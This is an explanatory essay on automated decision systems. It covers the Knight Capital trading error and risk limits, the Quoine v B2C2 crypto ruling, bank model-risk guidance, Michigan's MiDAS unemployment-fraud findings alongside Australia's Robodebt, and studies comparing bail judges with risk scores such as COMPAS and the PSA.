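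Watching the total on a screen did not work either. Senior staff saw a large position building in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions grew evenly to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

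People can instead decide in advance how much the firm may risk and have software enforce that limit. Suppose Knight had connected the router to a limit of $500 million on such positions. At the same even pace, the software would have blocked further orders after about three and a half minutes. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost roughly $35 million. The limit would have worked without anyone foreseeing the Power Peg error, because it depends only on the size of the position. But a limit tight enough to catch errors early will sometimes stop legitimate trading on a busy day.

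The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already required controls of this kind. Brokers must have automated checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital limits, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to be a duplicate. Knight had a price check, which stoped it from trading more than 9.5% away from the best market price at the time an order arrived. But the check allowed unlimited trading within that range and did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

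The SEC also faulted Knight for lacking written procedures for installing code on the router, a way to halt the router when it malfunctioned, and guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. European Union rules that took effect in 2018 are more explicit, requiring trading firms to test algorithms before using them and to have a kill function, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

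Under the American rule, a broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The certificate gives the regulator a named person to question, but the rule did not protect Knight. Its chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 that, because of a drafting error, said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate listed the existing controls without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but did not look for others like it.

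Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. That was less than 3% of what the error had already cost, so the penalty can't have given the firm much more reason to be careful. The rule matters more for the firm's customers and the people on the other side of the trades, who had no say in how Knight installed its software.

### Whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

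Knight's orders were mistakes, but they were also valid offers that other traders accepted. A Singapore case that ended on appeal in February 2020 concerned trades that automated systems made in April 2017. No human on either side knew about the trades until they were over.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own quoting program placed most of the orders that kept the market supplied with prices. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 but overlooked a related change to that program, which then could not fetch prices from other exchanges. Orders on the exchange became scarce. B2C2, a trading company, had programmed its software to use a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when there were too few orders to base a price on. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

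On 19 April the exchange's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market value. Although its terms described filled orders as irreversible, Quoine reversed the trades when it noticed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

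Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the two customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known it. Whether such a mistake voids a contract depends on what the other party knew. Because a program has no knowledge, the court considered the programmer's instead. It asked whether, when he wrote the software, he knew or ought to have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Judges can also consider what he learned between writing the program and when the contract was formed.

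B2C2's programmer passed this test. He had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the company if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about the terms of the contracts. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a four-judge majority upheld Quoine's liability for breach of contract.

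The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, understandably, since any human trader offered 250 times the market price would suspect an error. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a trading-floor meeting between parties who had deliberately chosen to trade without a last look. The majority's approach gives traders certainty and leaves the cost with the company whose system failed. Its weakness is that a programmer who never thinks about how others might go wrong is legally safer than one who does, although the "ought to have known" part of the test limits this.

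The test is harder to apply to software that learns. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers systems that are not. But a trained neural network can be deterministic in that sense and still behave in ways its developers didn't expect. For example, it might learn that quoting absurd prices is profitable when an exchange breaks down. Nobody intended this, so the deployer might keep the profit. But if the deployer's staff notice the pattern and leave the software running, they have the knowledge that B2C2's programmer lacked.

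### What bank supervisors now expect

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends testing models on data and periods not used to build them, comparing their outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring them as markets change. It also recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts criticise a model and have enough standing to get it changed. Under the guidance, banks should also validate models they buy from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

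These are sensible answers to overfitting, though the guidance contains no specific advice to count discarded versions. The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it probably would not have covered Power Peg. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving banks on their own to work out the risks of agents.

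The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the regulators, partly filled that gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework covers generative and agentic systems, including those used in market activities, but creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists controls such as rate limits, circuit breakers and kill switches, which Knight could have used. Human reviewers may need the information, time and authority to stop an action, and the OCC warns that oversight can become ineffective when they have to approve large volumes of actions.

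The OCC ties the strength of controls to the harm a failure could do. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions "could present greater risk" than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Knight's router illustrates this risk. Similarly, the market access rule requires a broker to apply its limits to an order whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model produced it.

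Limits contain the damage from a bad model but do not show whether the model is any good, which is harder to test when it is a language model. Training data that run to 2025 include accounts of the 2020 crash, so a backtest on 2020 prices partly tests the model's memory. A fair test uses only trading from after the training data end. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if updates or new prompts change its behaviour. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about 11 years of results to reach 99.9% confidence, and a vendor may replace the underlying model several times before then.

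## Unemployment fraud findings by computer: Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud. The agency let MiDAS make these findings for 22 months and later reversed most of them. The system used no machine learning. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, who presided over one of the lawsuits that followed, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

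### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

According to Lawson's ruling, MiDAS looked for discrepancies between employers' reports and what claimants had told the agency, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they did not reply, the software recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency and issued a notice. If they did not protest within 30 days, it demanded repayment with a penalty and interest. The agency took the money from the tax refunds and wages of those who did not pay.

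Claimants who replied to the agency could still be found to have committed fraud. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes an April 2016 report by the state's Auditor General on the two questions the agency asked: whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why she had thought she was entitled to benefits. Three of the seven preset answers to the second question led to a fraud finding even if she had answered "no" to the first. The auditors objected that a claimant who denies lying and says she needed the money has not admitted fraud.

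Of the 60 fraud findings the auditors sampled, 46 concerned 22 people who had not replied to the agency. It had not told them that it would treat silence as fraud. Their penalties came to $184,795, or about $8,400 each. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so someone overpaid by $6,000 could owe $30,000 in total. According to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, the state's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. This growth gave the agency little financial reason to doubt the findings.

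People had ordinary reasons for not replying. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The following May, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. She no longer had much reason to look, and she admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. A year later, the agency treated her silence as fraud and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. The penalty was for intentional deception, but MiDAS could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. A mismatch can show that an agency overpaid someone, but neither a mismatch nor an unanswered email can show that the person meant to deceive anyone.

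### Earnings spread over weeks without work

Some of the mismatches were false. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency paid benefits by the week. When it had no weekly figures, it divided the quarter's wages evenly among the weeks. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in 2014, and that the agency had overpaid her $362 in each. The agency demanded that she repay the $4,706 and pay a penalty of $18,824.

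Those weekly wages total about $9,535. If Cole had earned all of it in six of the weeks, she could have been entitled to benefits in the other seven. The overpayment would then have been $2,172, and a fourfold penalty would have been $8,688. Her case does not establish what she actually earned, because she later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly divided annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she would seem entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The government would claim back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she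 owed nothing.

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission found in July 2023 that the scheme was unfair and illegal, and that the government had gone ahead despite internal legal advice in 2014 that this kind of averaging was unlawful. The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

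Averaging wages gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every week. It works worst for people whose earnings change, and they include most people who claim unemployment benefits, who have usually just lost a job or are about to start one. An accurate quarterly or annual wage figure can therefore be invalid evidence of what someone earned in a particular week.

### How many findings were wrong

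The state first reviewed some of the fully automated findings in 2016. In August 2017 it published the results of a larger review, which covered fraud findings that claimants had not appealed.

| Review | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, decided by computer | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| 2017, decided by computer | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| 2017, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
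| 2017, total | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The 2016 figures come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), and the 2017 percentages come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The 93% figure became famous, and Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 findings, but it is too high for the whole set. If the 40,195 computer findings include all the cases from the first review, the state reversed about 74% of the rest.

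In most of the reversed cases, the Talent Investment Agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, the wages were from weeks when the person had not claimed benefits. The reviews upheld about 15% of the computer's fraud findings, against 56% for cases that went to an investigator. They cannot show how much fraud MiDAS missed, because they covered only people accused of fraud.

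The difference between 85% and 44% is large, but the investigators may not have caused it, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Suppose that 95% of findings based on a failure to reply are wrong, and 40% of findings against people who replied, no matter who makes them. If failures to reply account for 82% of the computer's cases and 7% of the investigators', the error rates will be about 85% and 44%, even though the investigators have improved nothing. The comparison would instead understate the investigators' effect if the software sent them the most doubtful cases.

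Staff probably had limited room to help, because they made fraud findings using the same decision rules as the software and the same averaged wages. An investigator who accepts that a claimant earned $733.45 every week will repeat the computer's mistake, however carefully she reads the rest of the file. By May 2017 the state had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, 72% of those because of averaging (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed wage averaging.

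It is also unclear what counted as staff involvement. In MiDAS's records, the word "batch" appeared beside every step the software took. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, but "batch" appeared beside the steps that decided and closed it, which took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's count of cases with staff involvement fell from about 28,000 in May 2017 to 22,589 in August, so the agency may have reclassified some cases.

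### Why claimants could not see a simple rule

MiDAS flagged most of the people in the Auditor General's sample under a rule that anyone who did not answer the questionnaire had committed fraud. The rule was simple, but claimants could not understand the decisions because the agency had not told them the rule, and its notices did not explain why it thought they had lied.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in 2023 that the notices sent to Cahoo and three others gave the employer, the period of benefits and the law at issue, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. They also explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, for example because the person had quit her job. On the more serious charge, they said only that the claimant's actions indicated that she had intentionally misled the agency or concealed information. Cahoo could have disputed a statement that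 she had quit much more easily than a claim about her intentions that came with no evidence.

The agency also made claimants disprove accusations it had not proved. Someone accused on the basis of averaged wages had to show which weeks she had worked, sometimes years later. When the state reviewed these cases, it reversed the fraud findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it complained that employers often would not. The agency had given claimants two weeks to produce evidence that it had trouble getting itself.

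### Who answered for the findings

Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff warned her that there were too many. The next month the Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make such findings, and she disputed this. The *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan also describes testimony from Stephen Geskey, the agency's policy head, that his superiors ignored his advice against the fraud rules. In January 2017 the state moved Moffett-Massey to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported.

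Cahoo and other claimants sued both officials, but the Sixth Circuit held in June 2023 that the officials were immune because they had not violated clearly established law. Earlier rulings protected people whose benefits the government had cut off while it was still paying them. These claimants had already stopped receiving benefits, and the agency had sent notices and offered appeals before it took any money months or years later. That delay helped the officials in court, although it had also made the notices easier to miss.

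A union, a legal centre and some of the accused, who had not asked for damages, won a settlement in February 2017 under which the state suspended collection and reviewed the fraud findings, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The review led the state to refund more than $20.8 million. A separate suit for damages, which Grant Bauserman and others began in 2015, reached the state's highest court twice. In July 2022 that court ruled 4–3, for the first time, that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if state law gives them no other remedy, as Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) explains.

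The state settled for $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, almost nine years after the case began, and more than 3,000 people were expected to receive a share, Bridge Michigan reported. The average share would be less than $6,700, before any legal fees. The final review had covered 49,910 people. Many of them had never paid anything, but Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement also excluded people from whom the state had first taken money before a cut-off date.

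The contractors' responsibility was harder to settle. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, argued that it had only followed instructions. The agency had supplied the decision rules, but FAST's contract required it to ensure that the letters met federal and state requirements on delivery. CSG Government Solutions, which advised the agency and managed the project, had recommended averaging wages and helped write a tender for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". But it had also advised the agency to have an examiner review each proposed decision and to make the questionnaire clearer, and the agency did neither.

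Lawson ruled in 2021 that a jury could find both companies responsible, reasoning that a contractor can be liable for harm it could foresee even if the state takes the final step. The Second Circuit later required a more direct link to hold CoreLogic responsible for a landlord's refusal, but that case was under housing law. No jury considered the claims against FAST and CSG. Lawson refused to let the claimants sue as a class, and the last four settled with the companies for $180,000 in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started. Both companies' lawyers maintained that they would have won at trial, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

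Michigan has since cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%, and a new state law prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Kohl adds that federal guidance now prevents states from making such decisions without human review. These rules would have stopped the findings that MiDAS made overnight. They would have done less in the roughly 9,900 cases where an investigator was involved and the state later reversed the finding, unless they also required the investigator to do more than apply the same rules to the same averaged wages.

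## Bail decisions: judges compared with risk scores

A judge who receives a risk score at a bail hearing is free to ignore it, whereas Michigan's fraud investigators applied the same rules as the software. In May 2018 a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and one missed court date came before Brian Asmus, a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin. The prosecution wanted him to deposit $300 before his release, but the recommendation based on his risk score was to release him on a promise to return. Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*. PBS Wisconsin reported that the man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but failed to appear for his sentencing in October.

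The score looked right in the summer but not in the autumn, and nobody can know whether a $300 deposit would have changed the outcome. Finding out whether scores improve bail decisions takes thousands of cases, and the researchers who have tried disagree.

### What the scores predict

Asmus was using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which was developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag if the risk of violence is high. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend either a signature bond, where the defendant only promises to return, or cash bail, where he stays in jail unless he can pay a deposit.

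COMPAS, sold by a company then called Northpointe, is more elaborate. It uses answers to 137 questions, given by defendants or taken from criminal records, to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts have used it for sentencing as well as bail. Northpointe told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

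Pretrial risk tools predict moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six of them with c-statistics between 0.64 and 0.73, which means that roughly two times in three, a defendant who gets into trouble will have had a higher score than one who does not.

"Trouble" here means what the courts and police recorded, so a defendant who commits an unsolved burglary counts as a success, and an innocent defendant who is arrested counts as a failure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more, because records of missed dates depend less on how many officers patrol a neighbourhood.

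### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016).

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
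| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied with the comparison in the third row. About six in ten defendants with high scores reoffend in either group, so a judge can read a high score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that this was how Northpointe's customers saw the scores, and that a defendant whom the software had wrongly marked as a future criminal would see them very differently.

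Both sides had their figures broadly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of equality cannot normally hold together. For any group and any cut-off score,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend (called precision in the hiring example). FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

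The formula follows from counting people. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffend, and the tool flags them (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Do not reoffend, but the tool flags them | 175 | 140 |
| Do not reoffend, in total | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 35% | 23% |

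The tool flags 500 people in group A and 400 in group B, and 65% of those flagged in each group reoffend (325 and 260). Group A therefore has more false positives, 175 compared with 140. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is higher. The base rates of reoffending in Chouldechova's version of the Broward data were 51% and 39%, close to those in the example.

A developer could equalise the error rates instead. If the tool missed 35% of reoffenders and flagged 29% of non-reoffenders in both groups, a flag would mean a 69% chance of reoffending in group A but only 60% in group B. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag less seriously for members of group B, so the groups would again be treated unequally. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Changing the cut-off does not remove it. Chouldechova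 found large gaps in the error rates even at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low.

ProPublica's figures therefore describe a real burden, since Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble were about twice as likely to get a bad score as white defendants who would have done the same. But the figures do not show that COMPAS treats a Black defendant worse than a white defendant with the same chance of rearrest. Northpointe's figures do not establish that the tool is fair either, because they rely on recorded base rates, which can misstate how often each group reoffends. Suppose half of each group commits a new crime, but police arrest all the offenders in group A and only 80% of those in group B. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 40%, and a tool that predicted arrests without bias would rate group A as more dangerous even though both groups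 reoffended at the same rate.

ProPublica's dataset also included too many reoffenders by mistake, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). This hardly affected the error rates that ProPublica had emphasised. It matters more for Northpointe's argument because, with the same error rates and the corrected reoffending rate, only a little over half of the people with medium or high scores would have reoffended.

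### Lay people and simulated judges

None of this shows whether a judge without COMPAS would have done better. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of Broward County defendants and asked who would reoffend. Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS about 65%. The majority answer from a group of people was right 67% of the time. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

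The researchers told participants after each answer whether it was correct, an advantage that judges lack. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), and people did considerably worse without this feedback. A judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did and never finds out what a detained one would have done. The participants saw only a few relevant facts in a standard order, whereas judges also receive police reports and victims' statements, and see the defendant. The experiment shows that COMPAS adds little to a few basic facts, but it provides almost no evidence about judges.

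Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges' bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers could reasonably evaluate the decisions by that outcome. They trained a machine-learning model on the records and asked what would have happened if it had made the decisions.

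The selective labels problem made the comparison difficult, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 15 miss court. The researchers would use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known and don't have to be guessed because all of them were released. If six of those ten missed court, jailing them would have left 80 released defendants and 12 missed dates, three fewer than the strict judge had.

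This works only for decisions stricter than the lenient judge's. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to test different assumptions about how they would have behaved if released. In one simulation, the model could reduce crime, which here mainly means missing a court date, by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could reduce racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

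The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of something minor and jailed low-risk people accused of something serious. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient judges at every level of risk, rather than adding only the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released. A model trained only to imitate the judges also did better than they did, just as formulas that copy hiring experts usually do better than the experts.

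Rambachan (2024), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. It clearly helped to let a model decide the types of case where judges made such mistakes. Whether the model should replace judges in every case depended on how one valued the different outcomes.

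### Judges who overrule a score

Judges usually see a risk score and then decide for themselves. No court has handed its bail decisions to a model like the one in the New York simulation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020, decided by 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city where judges saw scores. The judges went against 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

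A judge may overrule a score because she wants to release more people, or because she thinks it is wrong about a particular person. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants and 16 got into trouble, they estimated how many of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have got into trouble. If the estimate was 14, her choices had led to worse results than following the score would have, with the same number of people released.

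That estimate again required knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers compared judges who had released different shares of the low-scoring defendants. If 12% of those released got into trouble under judges who released 80%, and 13% under judges who released 90%, the trend suggests 14% if a judge had released them all. The method depends on that trend continuing. Without that assumption, Angelova and colleagues could conclude only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the score, a range they found by assuming the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant.

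An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the risk score. On average, the judges' decisions raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the score at the same release rate. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overruling the score at random. Hoffman and colleagues found something similar among managers who overruled job tests, but in the bail study 10% of the judges beat the score.

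The better judges overruled the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made different use of information that the score left out. The weaker judges were too suspicious of people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little, and paid too little attention to warnings from pretrial staff that a defendant might be dangerous. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

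Angelova and colleagues can say with some confidence that about six of the 62 judges do better than the score, but they warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify individual judges. Training every judge to ignore out-of-state addresses would therefore be easier to justify than letting only the best judges overrule the score.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing, a decision with more than one legitimate aim. In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for non-violent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The researchers compared offenders just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation with nearly identical offenders just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were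 about 23% shorter, so judges clearly paid attention to the recommendations. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison got one.

The scores shifted prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring offenders without changing the total. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, though it should have if judges had learned something new about risk. One reason was that judges were lenient with young offenders. Young offenders got high scores because age is among the best predictors of crime, but courts have long considered them less to blame. The scores raised their chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, compared with the 15 points expected if judges had followed the scores strictly.

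A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high risk score may know that he is likely to reoffend, so it would be a mistake to count the leniency as a prediction error, at least in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to detain young defendants, even where the law tells them to consider only risk. If so, the New York simulation exaggerates how badly judges predict. But Angelova and colleagues got similar results within groups of defendants of similar age, so leniency towards the young cannot explain much of what they found.

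### A randomised trial in Dane County

The studies in New York, Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city used cut-offs, judges' differing habits or changes in policy as substitutes for an experiment. Dane County ran a randomized experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, providing the PSA's report at only half of eligible bail hearings, chosen at random. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) give the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

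The commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner could see the PSA, compared with 58% when he could not. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group faced a new criminal charge or arrest before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The PSA also had no detectable effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

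Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seemed to change few defendants' behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% would behave badly on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

The second explanation makes the result much less surprising. In an early part of the data, seeing the PSA made commissioners agree with it about 6 percentage points more often. If it changed about six decisions in 100, and only one defendant in 20 responds to bail, it would have changed the behavior of roughly three defendants in 1,000. A trial of a few thousand cases could not detect so small an effect. The trial is good evidence that the PSA did not reduce crime in Dane County, but weak evidence about its effect in courts where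 the judge's decision determines who stays in jail.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used 1,891 early cases to estimate whether the commissioners set cash bail for the right people, meaning those who would have got into trouble on a signature bond. This question does not depend on whether bail works. They compared the two randomly assigned groups and found no significant improvement from the PSA.

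The researchers also estimated that the PSA alone would have required cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the commissioners, with or without it. Most of the additional bail would have been unnecessary. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the commissioners when given the same facts, though much stronger models have appeared since.

The county announced in Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that every eligible defendant in custody would get a PSA from January 2020, four years before the final report of these results.

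### Why the studies disagree

The New York simulation projected about a quarter less crime, while the Dane County trial found no change. Much of the gap arises because the simulation had a model make every decision, whereas the trial gave commissioners a score they could ignore. The commissioners went against the PSA in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it, and Virginia's judges used their scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little sign of judges relying too heavily on scores. So far judges seem more inclined to ignore the scores than to defer to them, though automation bias may be a serious danger elsewhere.

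The PSA's simplicity is a less convincing explanation. In the mid-Atlantic city, the points-based score outperformed most judges and predicted nearly as well as a machine-learning model of the kind used for New York. How well a score works may depend more on the place than on the method.

Angelova and colleagues found that a score beat most judges, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioners beat a score, but the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues set the score to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the commissioners' decisions.

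A score can look less accurate simply because it recommends cash bail more often. About a quarter of the Dane County defendants were linked to a new crime. If the county had demanded cash bail from 11 more defendants in every 100, chosen at random, about eight of them would have stayed out of trouble anyway and about three would not. Mistakes would therefore rise by about five per 100, even if no one had become worse at predicting. The PSA might have done better with a more lenient cut-off, although its weak results in the county give little reason to expect a large improvement.

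A risk score's usefulness also depends on which outcome it predicts. Much of what the New York model predicted was missed court dates, which are a poor proxy for violence because people sometimes miss court over a lost letter or a shift at work. Angelova and colleagues found similar results whether they counted missed dates, new arrests or only arrests for violence. In other places, though, a score that predicts missed dates well may predict violence poorly, and violence occurred in only 5% of the Dane County cases.

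Researchers also have to decide how bad a wrongful detention is compared with a wrongful release. Suppose following a risk score would jail 20 more harmless people than a judge would and prevent eight more crimes. If jailing a harmless person is half as bad as a crime, the 20 detentions count as ten crimes, so the judge does better. If it is a quarter as bad, they count as five, so the score does better.

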